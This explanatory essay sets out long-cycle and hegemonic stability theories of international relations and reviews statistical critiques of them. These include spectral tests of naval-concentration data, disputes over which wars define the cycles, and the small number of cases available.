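# Empirical and methodological critiques of long-cycle and hegemonic theories

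## What do long-cycle and hegemonic theories claim?

Long-cycle theory and hegemonic stability theory are international relations theories about what happens when one state becomes much stronger than the rest. Both rely on the idea of a hegemon, a state strong enough to make and enforce the main rules of the international system or the world economy. Long-cycle theorists hold that leadership passes from one state to the next about once a century, through a great war. Hegemonic stability theorists hold that an open, stable world economy is most likely, or only possible, when one state is dominant. Either claim, if true, would be relevant to current questions, such as whether artificial intelligence could make one country dominant and what would follow if it did.

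The economist Charles Kindleberger and the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner published the founding statements of hegemonic stability theory between 1973 and 1976. The Bretton Woods system, under which governments had tied their currencies to the dollar since the Second World War, had just collapsed. Cohen (2008) recalls in *A Really Big Question* that many observers saw the collapse as the beginning of the end of American dominance. George Modelski, a political scientist at the University of Washington, set out long-cycle theory in 1978.

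Terms vary by author. Modelski prefers "world leadership" to "hegemony", and he and his co-workers call the leading state a "world power". Goldstein (1988), in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, points out that some scholars even use "hegemon" for states that sought supremacy and failed, such as Napoleonic France.

### Modelski's long cycle

Modelski's account begins around 1500, when Portugal broke into the trade between Asia and Europe by sailing round Africa and clearing rival fleets from the Indian Ocean. Spain seized Portugal in 1580, but Spain's rebellious Dutch subjects captured the spice trade and became the leading power. A century later the Dutch needed English help against Louis XIV. While they fought him on land, the English navy took over the war at sea, and England in effect took over the leadership. Britain kept it through a second great struggle with France, which ended in 1815.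 The United States took Britain's place during the two world wars, which Modelski treats as one conflict.

Each long cycle has four phases. Rasler and Thompson give the dates below in *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*. Each row here starts with the war that brought the leading state to power, so the American cycle begins in 1914 although American leadership begins in 1945.

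| Leading state | Global war | World power | Delegitimation | Deconcentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1494–1516 | 1516–1540 | 1540–1560 | 1560–1580 |
| Netherlands | 1580–1609 | 1609–1640 | 1640–1660 | 1660–1688 |
| Britain (first cycle) | 1688–1714 | 1714–1740 | 1740–1763 | 1763–1792 |
| Britain (second cycle) | 1792–1815 | 1815–1850 | 1850–1873 | 1873–1914 |
| United States | 1914–1945 | 1945–1973 | 1973–2000 | 2000–2030 |

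From the start of one global war to the start of the next, the four completed cycles last 86, 108, 104 and 122 years.

In this theory, a global war is a generation-long war from which the next leading state emerges. Rasler and Thompson count only conflicts that end with power concentrated again under a leader, so they exclude the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 despite its destruction. In each global war, they see the incumbent leader and its allies on one side and a principal challenger on the other. The challenger has never won, but twice the incumbent came out of the war as the junior partner of its own ally, first the Dutch to the British and then the British to the Americans.

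Mandle (2025), in *Modelski's Long Cycle Revisited*, explains the phases through the demand for international order and the supply of it. During a global war, demand is high but no state can supply order. In the world power phase, the victor supplies it and other states welcome it, with Britain after the Congress of Vienna and the United States after 1945 as the standard examples. Demand falls in the delegitimation phase, when the leader still supplies order but other states feel safe enough to resent its rules. In deconcentration, demand remains low and the leader is no longer able or willing to supply order. Rivals arm, alliances form, and the next global war approaches.

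Modelski uses a second set of names for the same phases when he traces the rise of the next leader. Delegitimation becomes "agenda-setting", deconcentration becomes "coalition-building", global war becomes "macrodecision" and world power becomes "execution". He bases these names on an analogy with elections. In *The Evolution of Global Politics*, Modelski (1995) treats global wars as collective choices that bind the whole system for a time, and Britain's second cycle as a second term in office. A successful candidate needs forces with global reach, the leading economy, an open society and a readiness to deal with the problems of the day. Challengers fail because they lose the war or lack one of these qualifications.

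Rasler and Thompson attribute the cycle to technological change. New industries emerge in clusters, and a cluster tends to appear first in one country. These leading sectors (new, fast-growing industries whose early control carries a state to leadership) earn the surplus that pays for a navy, which helps to win the war. Victory then makes a second burst of innovation possible. In Britain's second cycle, the first burst was in cotton and iron and the second in railways and steam. In the United States, the first was in steel, chemicals and electrical goods and the second in cars, aircraft and electronics. Decline starts when the industries mature, other countries copy them, and firms at home prefer their old, still profitable lines to risky new ones.

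Modelski and William Thompson count warships to determine which state leads and when. They use naval strength as the measure of global reach because long-distance trade went by sea, and a state with a fleet could protect its own routes and cut those of its rivals. They call a state a "global power" if it has at least 10 per cent of the world's naval capability and operates beyond its home waters. Nine states have qualified since 1494. A "world power" has at least 50 per cent, a share that only Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have reached.

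The index of naval power changes with the technology. Up to 1654 it counts state-owned, armed sailing ships fit for the ocean. From 1655 to 1860 it counts ships of the line, with a minimum number of guns that rises from 30 to 60. Battleships follow. Naval spending is a second indicator from 1816 to 1945, and after 1945 the index combines heavy aircraft carriers, nuclear attack submarines and sea-based warheads. According to Modelski and Thompson's figures, which Mandle reports, Britain had 66 per cent of the world's warships in 1816 and the United States had 61.3 per cent of warship tonnage in 1945. The index excludes armies and national income, so Portugal could lead the world in 1512 with 112 warships even though its income per head was below that of Habsburg Spain and Genoa.

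### Gilpin on hegemonic war and decline

Gilpin describes a similar sequence but without fixed timing. In *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (1988), he takes from Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, the idea that the power of states grows unevenly. A system is stable while it is clear which state is dominant. As a lesser state grows faster, the division of territory, the ranking of states and the economic rules match the real distribution of power less and less, until a minor crisis sets off a war over the whole arrangement. Gilpin finds three such wars in modern history: the Thirty Years' War, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the conflict that began in 1914. He explains decline mostly in financial terms. *Equilibrium and Decline* (1981), a chapter of his book *War and Change in World Politics*, argues that the cost of armies, subsidies to allies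 and upkeep of the world economy tends to rise faster than the dominant state's ability to pay. Rasler and Thompson accept that this burden is real but treat it as secondary, because in their view a leader becomes overcommitted when it is already declining, and as a result of that decline.

### Two versions of hegemonic stability theory

In *The World in Depression* (1973), Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. In Cohen's summary of Kindleberger, a stabiliser must keep its market fairly open to other countries' goods, keep lending abroad when times are bad, and provide emergency finance in a crisis.

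Stability is a public good, meaning that nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one user's benefit does not reduce anyone else's. A country that keeps its market open during a slump bears the cost alone but shares the benefit with everyone. If the country is small, its sacrifice hardly changes the outcome, so it does better to look after itself and hope that others will act. When all countries are small or middle-sized, they all reason this way and provide too little stability. A dominant state is large enough to provide stability by itself and has enough at stake to do so. Kindleberger therefore concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

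Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, call this the collective goods version and distinguish it from a security version, which they trace to Gilpin and to Krasner's own earlier work. In the collective goods version, every country would gain from openness, and the only obstacle is getting someone to provide it. The security version drops the assumption of a common interest. Trade may enrich two countries but one faster than the other, and wealth can buy weapons, so a state that fears its trading partner may refuse a bargain that would leave both better off. A dominant state can accept openness that a state worried about an equal could not, because it is far enough ahead to let others gain without risking its own security.

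In *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976), Krasner assumes that governments care about national income, growth, social stability and political power. He argues that openness raises income everywhere but unsettles workers, who have to move as prices change. This disruption is smaller in a large, developed economy, where trade is a small share of the economy and skilled labour moves more easily. Such an economy also loses least if trade stops, so it can threaten its partners with closure. Openness helps its growth as long as it keeps its technological lead, but over time may give competitors the knowledge they need to catch up. A rising hegemon therefore has good reason to want open trade. It also has the means to get it, by offering access to its market or withholding aid, and only rarely by force.

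In Krasner's scheme, open trade can arise without a hegemon. It has a good chance among many small, highly developed states, though he doubted that they could agree on a sound monetary system. It is least likely among a few very large states at unequal levels of development.

The political scientist Robert Keohane named the theory in 1980 but did not accept it. He described it in terms of international regimes, meaning the rules, norms and procedures around which states' expectations converge in one area, such as trade or oil. The theory, as he put it, holds that dominance by a single country best produces strong regimes, with precise rules that states mostly obey, and that a decline in dominance should weaken them.

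### Timing, cause, effect and forecast

Long-cycle and hegemonic theories make claims about when leadership changes, what causes the change, how dominance affects international order, and what comes next. These claims are easy to confuse, and a reader impressed by the dates of past leadership changes may mistake them for evidence about tariffs. Any of the claims can be wrong independently of the others. For example, leadership might change hands at irregular intervals and still have the effects on trade that Kindleberger described.

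Only Modelski and his co-workers claim that leadership changes at regular intervals. Their claim would be weaker if the changes of leader, dated from naval shares alone, were no more evenly spaced than chance would produce, or if a new state's naval share passed 50 per cent in the middle of another's cycle. A great war that produced no leader would be harder to use as evidence against them, because by their definition it would not be a global war. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to fix the list of wars before looking at who won them.

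The theories make different causal claims, so different observations would count against them. Rasler and Thompson claim that industrial leadership comes before naval leadership. A state that gained command of the sea without an earlier lead in new industries would be a counterexample, as would one that lost its leadership while still ahead in innovation. Their statistical tests of the sequence cover only the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Gilpin's theory is harder to refute. He calls the uneven growth of power a necessary but not sufficient cause of hegemonic war, so a peaceful change of leading state does not refute him. A system-wide war that broke out while the ranking of states was secure would, except that he also allows mistaken perceptions to cause war. For example, Athens may already have been past its peak when Sparta chose war in the belief that Athens was still rising. He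 concedes that the theory, like that of biological evolution, explains what has happened but makes no testable predictions.

Hegemonic stability theory is chiefly a claim about the effects of hegemony. Krasner proposes measuring tariffs, trade as a share of national income, and how far trade is confined to regional blocs. If tariffs rose and blocs hardened while a hegemon was gaining strength, that would count against both versions of the theory. So would trade that stayed open long after the hegemon had lost its lead, unless the world by then consisted of Krasner's many small, rich states. Other evidence would distinguish between the versions. If several middling powers jointly kept markets open and lent in a crisis, Kindleberger's claim that only a single state can stabilise the system would be wrong. If states opened their markets to rivals they had reason to fear, that would count against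 the security version.

To make forecasts, these theories need an extra premise about where the world now stands. Webb and Krasner report that in the mid-1970s Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner all warned that the United States had lost its dominance and that closure and instability would follow. Continued openness would show that forecast to be wrong, but it would not by itself show whether the error lay in the theory or in the belief that the United States had lost its dominance. Gilpin does not claim to know when the next hegemonic war will come, but in *Long-Term Trends in World Politics* (2005) Modelski places the next macrodecision between 2026 and 2050. He adds that it need not be a war and thinks a second American term of leadership is the most likely result. Either a war between great powers or a peaceful settlement among democracies would fit this forecast. A contest for leadership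 that came decades late would not fit it, nor would a quarter-century without a serious contest.

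## Do five centuries of data show a regular cycle?

Tests on naval power and great-power war since the 1490s have not shown a regular cycle that runs through the whole period. Naval power does rise and fall over long stretches, and at times one state has had more warships than all the others combined. The dispute is over whether these movements recur at roughly equal intervals, as Modelski's theory predicts, or are just the slow, uneven drift found in many historical series.

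### What a cycle would look like

If world leadership changed hands every 110 years, a graph of naval concentration would look like a wave. The line would rise as one state gained command of the sea, fall as rivals built fleets, and peak again after 110 years. Wars and budget crises would make the line irregular, so the wave might be hard to see by eye.

Spectral analysis splits a time series into waves of different lengths and measures how much each contributes to the ups and downs. The analyst plots this contribution, called spectral density, against frequency, the number of times a wave repeats per year. A regular 110-year cycle appears as a peak at a frequency of 1/110, or about 0.009, well above the points on either side. If each year's value were independent of the year before, the plot would be flat apart from random bumps.

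American presidential elections are an example of data that do show a cycle. *Cycles in Politics* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Soares, 2011) applied spectral analysis to the Democratic share of the presidential vote since 1856 and found a peak at 26 years, which corresponds to about 13 good years for each party in turn.

The peak has to stand out, because a sum of waves can reproduce any series, even one with no cycle. Goldstein's *Defining Long Cycles* gives the example of E. R. Dewey, whose Foundation for the Study of Cycles broke down many kinds of social and natural records into waves. Dewey reported a cycle of close to 50 years in an index of battles over 2,500 years, but he also found cycles of several other lengths in it. His journal listed so many cycles that each volume indexed them by length.

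### Beck's standard

In *The Illusion of Cycles in International Relations* (1991), the political scientist Nathaniel Beck argued that a model of a cycle is meaningful only if it has a fixed period. The period must also be detectable. When a test cannot rule out that a series has no dominant long cycle, Beck wrote, "we would normally conclude that a cycle does not exist" (quoted in Aguiar-Conraria et al.).

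*When is a Wave a Wave?* (Silverberg 2005) reports another reason Beck distrusted cycles that historians date by inspection: any stationary series can be divided into spells above and below its average. A series is stationary if its average, its variability and the links between one year and later years stay the same over time. The spells can arise simply because random effects take time to fade. Suppose a state's share of the world's warships each year is mostly its share from the year before plus a random change. A few good years of shipbuilding will keep it above average for decades, and a few bad ones will then keep it below. A historian could date and name every spell but would not know whether the next would last 20 years or 90.

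Silverberg compares this with the flow of the Nile. In the Bible, Joseph foresees a cycle of seven years of plenty and seven of famine. In 1951 Harold Hurst showed that the real river has no such cycle, although years of high flow cluster together far more than chance would produce, as do years of low flow. Knowing this helps engineers decide how large to build a dam, but it doesn't help farmers predict when the next drought will begin.

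Beck's standard is strict, but a fixed period would make a cycle useful for forecasting. An observer who knew the period and the date of the last peak could predict the date of the next. Without a fixed period, the observer needs some other sign that a change of leader is near.

### Silverberg's test of the naval data

Gerald Silverberg, an economist at Maastricht University, tested Modelski and Thompson's naval figures, which they had updated and shared with him. He first had to decide how to turn the fleets of several states into a single number for each year.

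Modelski and Thompson had two such measures, and Silverberg found problems with both. For their "leading power" index, they name the leading state for each period between the wars they consider decisive, then calculate its share of the ships held by all states above a 10 per cent threshold. Silverberg objects that this builds their own dating of the cycle into the index. The state they name did not always have the largest fleet, for example during parts of the seventeenth century and between the two world wars.

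Their other index measures how concentrated naval power is among all the powers, but Silverberg found errors in the calculation. In some years the shares added up to as much as 10 per cent more or less than the whole. The count of powers sometimes included states that had dropped out and sometimes did not. He could not explain some of the values.

He therefore rescaled the shares so that they added up to one, a repair he describes as "quick and dirty", and calculated a Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate an industry. To obtain it, one squares each share and adds up the squares. Take four navies with 50, 20, 15 and 15 per cent of the world's naval power:

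0.50² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.335

One navy with every ship would score 1. Four equal navies would score 0.25, and ten would score 0.1. Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so the leader in this example has half the ships but contributes three-quarters of the total.

The same figures show why miscounting the powers matters. Modelski and Thompson's concentration formula subtracts 1/N from the sum of squares, divides the result by 1 − 1/N and takes the square root, where N is the number of powers. With four powers this gives 0.337. If a fifth state with no ships is counted, the index rises by more than a fifth, to 0.411, although no fleet has changed. The Herfindahl index is 0.335 in both cases.

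Silverberg then calculated the spectrum of this index. He found no peak that stood out from the usual noise, either at about 110 years or at any other length. On a log-log plot, the points fell close to a straight line with a slope of −1.83. Modelski and Thompson's own leading power index gave a similar result, so even the measure with their dating built in showed no clear cycle.

A straight line on such a plot is a power law. Here, spectral density rises steadily with the length of the wave and has no peak at any particular length. Each doubling of the length multiplies the density by about 3.6, so a 100-year wave has about 68 times the density of a 10-year wave. Economists have known since the 1960s that many economic series have spectra of this general shape.

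Silverberg also estimated how slowly the effects of a shock fade, using a parameter called d. It is 0 when shocks fade quickly and 1 for a random walk, in which each change is independent of the last and its effect never fades. For naval concentration he obtained 0.89, close to a random walk. A series with that value should have a spectral slope of about −1.78 at long wavelengths, which fits the observed spectrum well. Knowing the concentration in one generation therefore helps a good deal in predicting concentration in the next, but not in predicting when a leader will fall.

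The test is limited by the length of the series, whose 507 yearly values cover fewer than five cycles of 110 years. The natural long waves to compare in such a series are those that fit into it a whole number of times, and the nearest to 110 years are 127 and 101 years. A real but slightly uneven cycle would spread its contribution over both and might not rise above the noise. Silverberg also judged the 110-year wave from the plot, without a significance test. His result is strong evidence against a strictly regular cycle with large swings, but weaker evidence against a less regular one.

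In 1993, Diana Richards rejected strict periodicity in Modelski and Thompson's leading power series. She proposed that the series was chaotic, meaning that a few variables drive it by fixed rules but small differences soon make its path unpredictable. Silverberg could not reproduce her result for that series. He found some signs of chaos in his own index but considered the evidence rather weak because the record is so short. If naval power were chaotic, some short-term forecasting might be possible, but not the long-term forecasting that a regular cycle would allow.

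### How a short record produces a long cycle

An analyst who expects a cycle can easily misread a power-law spectrum. The longest waves contribute most, but a wave as long as the record completes only one cycle, so it looks the same as a trend, and analysts usually remove trends first. The longest wave that can repeat within a record of T years is T/2 years long, so the highest peak appears there. The analyst therefore finds a 60-year cycle in 120 years of data and a 120-year cycle in 240 years of data from the same process, whereas a real cycle would stay the same length as the record grew.

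Silverberg uses this to explain why economists, who had only 100 to 150 years of statistics, kept finding "long waves" of 50 to 60 years in prices and output. The argument applies less directly to Modelski's 110-year cycle, because half of five centuries is about 250 years. The more serious problem for Modelski is that no peak appears at 110 years.

Some authors have claimed cycles longer than their data. In *The War/Hegemony Debate 1*, Goldstein criticises J. Zvi Namenwirth for finding a 152-year cycle of values in American party platforms from 120 years of platforms. Namenwirth's separate estimates of the cycle's length ranged from 104 to 232 years, and he assumed that they were all imprecise measurements of the same cycle.

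In 2003 Modelski and Tessaleno Devezas proposed a broader set of nested processes, including generations of about 30 years, economic waves of 60, leadership cycles of 120 and a process of democratisation lasting 250. They reported that the number of repetitions of each process fell with its length according to a power law with an exponent of −0.9991. Silverberg points out that this is true by definition. A 60-year process fits into any span of history twice as often as a 120-year process, so the exponent has to be −1 whatever happened.

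### When is one state dominant?

The dates of each state's dominance also depend on how much concentration an analyst requires. Silverberg applied thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5 to his index and, for each threshold, recorded which state had the largest fleet on the high seas in every year above it.

A simple case shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose there is one leader, and three rivals share the remaining ships equally. The leader then needs the following share to pass:

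| Threshold | Share the leader needs |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 per cent |
| 0.30 | 44 per cent |
| 0.35 | 52 per cent |
| 0.40 | 59 per cent |
| 0.50 | 68 per cent |

A threshold of 0.2 rules out almost nothing, since even five equal navies would meet it. As the threshold rises, each period of dominance starts later and ends earlier. A dip in the middle can split one period into two, and a weak leader can disappear from the list.

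Modelski and Thompson's own figures illustrate this if we again assume three equal rivals. Britain, with 66 per cent of the world's warships in 1816, would score about 0.47, which counts as dominant at a threshold of 0.4 but not at 0.5. The United States had 61.3 per cent of warship tonnage in 1945, for a score of 0.43, and 71.8 per cent in 1949, according to Mandle, for a score of 0.54. American dominance would have begun by 1945 at the lower threshold, but only by 1949 at the higher one.

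In data on real fleets, Silverberg found that naval concentration was between 0.25 and 0.35 for most of the five centuries, the range where small changes in the threshold matter most. With thresholds in that range, the record breaks into periods of different lengths with gaps between them, which he finds closer to a fractal than to a clean cycle. He thinks a threshold between 0.25 and 0.3 best matches the periods of dominance that naval historians usually describe. He also notes that one could vary Modelski and Thompson's 50 per cent threshold in the same way.

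His method also has a weakness, because the index measures concentration rather than leadership. Two equal navies with no other rivals would score 0.5. Even under the strictest threshold, this stand-off would count as dominance by whichever side had one more ship.

### Fifty-year cycles in war deaths

Goldstein's evidence for a shorter cycle comes from deaths in war. In *Data Analysis 3*, he uses Jack Levy's list of 119 wars that involved at least one great power between 1495 and 1975. In 64 of them, great powers fought on both sides. Levy gives only a total of battle deaths for each war, so Goldstein spreads it over the war's years, assigning the first and last years half as many deaths as the others. He uses a logarithmic scale to keep the twentieth century from obscuring the earlier data. He then identifies ten peaks and ends each cycle with its peak war.

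| Peak war | Peak years | Length of cycle in years |
|---|---|---|
| First and Second Wars of Charles V | 1521–1529 | incomplete |
| Fifth War of Charles V | 1552–1556 | 28 |
| War of the Armada | 1593–1604 | 47 |
| Thirty Years' War, last phase | 1635–1648 | 44 |
| War of the Spanish Succession | 1701–1713 | 65 |
| Seven Years' War | 1755–1763 | 50 |
| Napoleonic Wars | 1803–1815 | 52 |
| Franco-Prussian War | 1870–1871 | 56 |
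| First World War | 1914–1918 | 47 |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 27, possibly incomplete |

The eight complete cycles average 49 years. The four that ended between 1763 and 1918 are fairly regular, at 47 to 56 years. Goldstein concedes that the early peaks are weak. He also calls the Second World War, the deadliest war on Levy's list, an anomaly because it came much too soon after the First.

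Silverberg used the same death counts, but because so many years have no deaths, he first fitted a statistical model for counts of events instead of calculating the spectrum directly. The model allowed for a long-term trend and for a change in 1815, after which wars between great powers became rarer but more severe. It also allowed deaths to cluster in time more than random events would, and the clustering was strong. He then subtracted the model's predictions and looked for cycles in the remainder.

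The spectrum had no peak at 50 years or at any other length. It again looked roughly like a power law for waves of 8 to 100 years, and was flat outside this range. The results for all wars involving great powers were similar. Beck had earlier run a spectral analysis on the deaths themselves, without such a model, and Silverberg reports that the result was not very different.

Beck urged caution about his own test because spectral analysis assumes a stationary series, and the mean and variance of this one change in 1815. By his figures, which Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues report, average severity on Goldstein's scale fell from 1.45 before 1815 to 0.46 afterwards, while the variance rose from 0.72 to 1.28. A strict analysis would have to split the record at 1815, which would leave far fewer repetitions of any cycle to test.

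### Cycles that do not keep calendar time

Goldstein rejected Beck's standard for reasons he had set out before Beck's article appeared. He defines a cycle as a repeating sequence of events driven by an inner dynamic, and considers regular timing only a superficial feature. He measures long waves in "cycle time", where each upswing or downswing counts as one unit however many years it lasts. Trotsky had compared economic cycles to a heartbeat, and the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein compared social cycles to breathing, which is clearly cyclical even though no two breaths take exactly the same time.

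Goldstein proposed an inner dynamic that links war to the economy. When production and investment grow, states compete for scarce resources and have more money for war. A major war then raises prices and lowers real wages. After it ends, the economy recovers and the sequence begins again, but nothing in this dynamic determines how long each stage must last.

Silverberg replied that cycle time makes the claim too easy to satisfy. Almost any random process has ups and downs, and all of them would count as cycles if each could be any length. Silverberg thinks Beck's criticism holds unless Goldstein supplies a rule for converting calendar years into cycle time. He also does not accept that a feedback loop is enough to make a cycle. In a simple model of economic growth, investment raises output and higher output raises investment, but this feedback loop produces steady growth with no cycle.

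Physiologists have evidence for the breathing cycle apart from its timing, because they can watch the lungs and measure thousands of breaths. Long-cycle theorists have only four completed cycles of world leadership, on Modelski's dates, and no agreed mechanism to observe. A looser claim about cycle length could still be testable. If they said that every cycle must last between 80 and 130 years, for example, a cycle of 40 or 200 years would count against them.

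Goldstein accepts Beck's point that in a single series only regular timing can distinguish a real cycle from random ups and downs. He therefore looks at many series together. If prices, production and war rise and fall together across the world economy, he considers it safe to conclude that a deeper process is at work. By this reasoning, the naval series cannot show a cycle by itself unless its timing is regular, and Silverberg found that it is not.

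Silverberg also has a partial answer to the argument from several series. He and Doris Lehnert had built a model of an economy in which innovations arrive at random. Output in the model reacted to them with a delay and magnified their irregularity. When they divided the model's output into long waves, innovation appeared to move in step with those waves, although it had no waves of its own. Series can therefore move together because one drives the other, without a cycle in either. Beck also found a statistical link between wars and inflation while rejecting cycles in both.

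In Silverberg's account, events such as wars and inventions happen unpredictably and in clusters. Each cluster can start the rise and later decline of a technology or a nation, a process that varies in length. Many such life cycles added together produce a power-law spectrum. Rasler and Thompson's account of leading sectors could fit this picture, since leadership could still depend on new industries even if they did not arrive on a schedule. Silverberg compares the situation with earthquakes, where scientists know how much rarer large ones are than small ones but cannot say when the next will strike.

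### Wavelets and temporary cycles

Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues looked for a way around the dispute between Beck and Goldstein. Spectral analysis shows how much a wave of a given length contributes to the whole record, but not when. An analyst could therefore miss a cycle that lasted only a century, or mistake it for a permanent one. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues instead used wavelets, which are short waves that fade on either side of a centre. The analyst slides a wavelet along the record, stretches or compresses it to match longer or shorter cycles, and records how well it fits at each date. The result is a map of these fits, with dates on one axis and cycle lengths on the other.

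To show the difference between spectral and wavelet analysis, they constructed a hundred years of artificial data. The data had a 10-year cycle throughout, plus a 3-year cycle that gave way to a 5-year cycle between years 40 and 60. Spectral analysis detected the 3-year and 10-year cycles but missed the 5-year cycle. The wavelet map showed all three at roughly the right dates.

Their results on American elections show that the problem also occurs in real data. Spectral analysis had made a 26-year cycle in presidential voting look permanent, along with a cycle of about the same length in the House of Representatives. The presidential cycle was statistically significant only between about 1900 and 1970. The House cycle was present from the start of the record in 1854 but disappeared after the 1940s.

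In a 2012 study in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues analysed Goldstein's series of war deaths from 1495 to 1975. They found no cycle before the mid-1600s. From the early 1700s to the mid-1800s they found a cycle of around 60 years, significant at the 10 per cent level, which was replaced by one of around 30 years in the twentieth century. They also found a weaker cycle of about 20 years between 1750 and 1800.

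The finding gives a little support to Goldstein, who had argued that the length of the cycle changed over time. A 60-year cycle could repeat only about two and a half times between the early 1700s and the mid-1800s. The 30-year cycle probably reflects little more than the gap between the two world wars, and it appears near the end of the record, where wavelet estimates are less reliable. If the significance test was applied separately at each date and cycle length, as is common with wavelets, some apparent cycles would also pass at the 10 per cent level by chance. Silverberg had warned that peaks confined to one part of a record are probably random noise, and two or three repetitions are too few to rule this out.

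Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues also tested Goldstein's claim that war leads prices by one to five years. This test matters more for his argument, which relies on several series moving together. They found that war deaths and British inflation moved together in some periods, such as after 1875 for cycles of 18 to 45 years. Before then, war did not have a strong cycle of its own in the periods when the two series moved together. They concluded that there was little support for the idea that cycles in war consistently come before cycles in inflation. They added that a proper test would have to control for the other causes of inflation, such as interest rates and government spending.

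They did not test the naval data, so their results apply to Goldstein's war cycle but not to Silverberg's finding about the 110-year cycle.

Some authors who still use these theories now claim less for them. *War Cycles*, a study of industrial production since 1740 and of war deaths, cites Beck and Silverberg and proposes the terms "tendencies" or "waves" instead of "cycles". Mandle uses Modelski's long cycle as a "historical lens" for comparing the United States with Britain before 1914, and says he does not try to prove that the cycle can predict anything. His comparison avoids Beck's objection because it does not need a fixed period. But without a fixed period, the number of years since the last global war gives no reason to expect another in a particular decade, and the comparison has to rest on how alike the two cases are.

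## How much can about five cases prove?

Modelski's history of world leadership has five global wars and four leading states, with Britain leading twice. This creates a small-N problem, the difficulty of testing a general claim on a handful of cases. It also allows post hoc dating, in which a theorist chooses which wars belong in the series, and when each began, after seeing the outcomes the series is meant to explain. With only five cases, moving a date or swapping one war for another can make the pattern appear or vanish.

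### Four lists of the great wars

Specialists disagree about which wars belong in the series. Modelski's list below comes from *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*. Goldstein in *Long cycles* (1988), Gilpin in his 1988 article, and Wallerstein in a 1983 essay each name only three hegemonic wars.

| War | Modelski | Goldstein | Wallerstein | Gilpin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars in Italy and the Indian Ocean, 1494–1517 | yes | no | no | no |
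| Dutch–Spanish wars, 1579–1609 | yes | no | no | no |
| Thirty Years' War, 1618–1648 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Wars against Louis XIV, 1688–1713 | yes | no | no | no |
| French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, 1792–1815 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| First and Second World Wars, 1914–1945 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All four lists agree on only two wars, those that ended in 1815 and 1945. The choice of list also determines the length of the cycle found in the same five centuries. Modelski's wars begin about 105 years apart on average, while Goldstein's begin 175 and 121 years apart, an average of 148.

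Modelski's first leader is Portugal, although Wallerstein regarded Spain as the dominant power of the sixteenth century. According to *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, Modelski chose Portugal because it had seized the heart of the existing world trading system, whereas Spain "operated on the fringes and never developed a truly global outlook". He conceded that there was some case for calling the system bipolar, since the two states had divided the lands outside Europe between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas. Rasler and Thompson rely on the historian Ludwig Dehio's account of European power struggles, but Dehio did not consider either Portugal or the Netherlands a world power in Modelski's sense, and he stressed England's superiority from as early as 1588. Portugal leads Spain in warships but would trail it in soldiers or territory.

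Modelski differs most from the others on the Thirty Years' War (1618 to 1648). Rasler and Thompson leave it out because, by their reckoning, no new leader emerged from it. Modelski has the Dutch order already in place by 1609, when Spain signed a truce, nine years before the war began. Goldstein also counts the Dutch as a hegemon but links their rise to the war. Dutch leadership fits both Modelski's theory and Goldstein's, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

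Modelski counts Britain twice because restoring the order it had led took another generation of war, from 1792 to 1815. He also saw something new in the second term, when London became the centre of world banking and shipping and British industry took the lead. But the same state led before and after the war. If we count Britain once, its cycle lasts 226 years, from 1688 to 1914, while the two earlier cycles lasted 85 and 109. The regularity of the series depends heavily on splitting Britain's lead in two.

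All four authors treat the two world wars as a single conflict. Modelski argues that the United States could have taken over after 1918 but declined to, and that the resulting lack of authority attracted a second challenge. This is a reasonable reading of the interwar years, but it also removes an awkward case. The First World War on its own was a system-wide war that produced no new leader, and the next such war began only 21 years after it ended.

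Researchers must also choose how to measure naval power. Modelski and Thompson credit Britain with 58 per cent of the world's naval power in 1865. Mandle points out that a newer dataset by Brian Crisher and Mark Souva, which counts tonnage and includes more kinds of ship, gives 28.5 per cent for the same year. Britain therefore passes Modelski and Thompson's 50 per cent threshold for a world power only on their own count. Mandle uses the newer data and drops the threshold, so a leader needs only the largest share.

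The economic side of the theory was flexible too. Modelski at first tied each leadership cycle to two long economic waves. He dated the years from 1913 to 1946 as a single upswing, interrupted by the Great Depression, and the boom from 1946 to 1973 as a downswing. Most other scholars date these waves almost the other way round. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* adds that the model never explained why a leadership cycle should contain two long waves rather than one or three. By 1984 Modelski was treating the political and economic cycles as separate processes, which left the century-long period without an explanation that could be tested independently of the list of wars.

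### Illustration 1: five fits in five cases

Suppose we accept Modelski's list and agree that all five cases fit his pattern. If the cases are independent and the pattern holds in each with probability p, the chance that all five fit is p⁵. When p is 0.55, a pattern that holds only slightly more often than not, this happens about one time in twenty.

Statisticians call 55 per cent the 95 per cent lower bound on the true rate. A rate of 90 or 100 per cent would fit the record better than 55 per cent does. But five cases cannot rule out a rate of 60 per cent, and a forecaster would treat a rule that fails two times in five very differently from one that never fails.

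The bound depends on how many cases the list contains:

| Fits in a row | 95 per cent lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 2 (the wars on all four lists) | 22 per cent |
| 3 (Goldstein's list) | 37 per cent |
| 5 (Modelski's list) | 55 per cent |
| 29 | 90 per cent |

At one case every 110 years, it would take about 3,200 years to collect 29.

### Illustration 2: how flexible dating weakens the evidence

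The bound is calculated from the five fits without accounting for how surprising they would be if there were no cycle. The likelihood ratio accounts for this by measuring how much more probable the evidence is if a theory is true than if it is false. Assuming that long-cycle theory guarantees a fit in every case, the five fits have probability 1 if the theory is true.

Even if there were no cycles, an analyst who could choose which wars, dates and measures to use might find a fit for each case with probability 0.9. The probability of five fits would then be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the likelihood ratio would be 1/0.59, or about 1.7. If strict rules were fixed in advance, the probability of each fit might be only 0.5. The probability of five fits would then be about 0.03, and the likelihood ratio would be 32.

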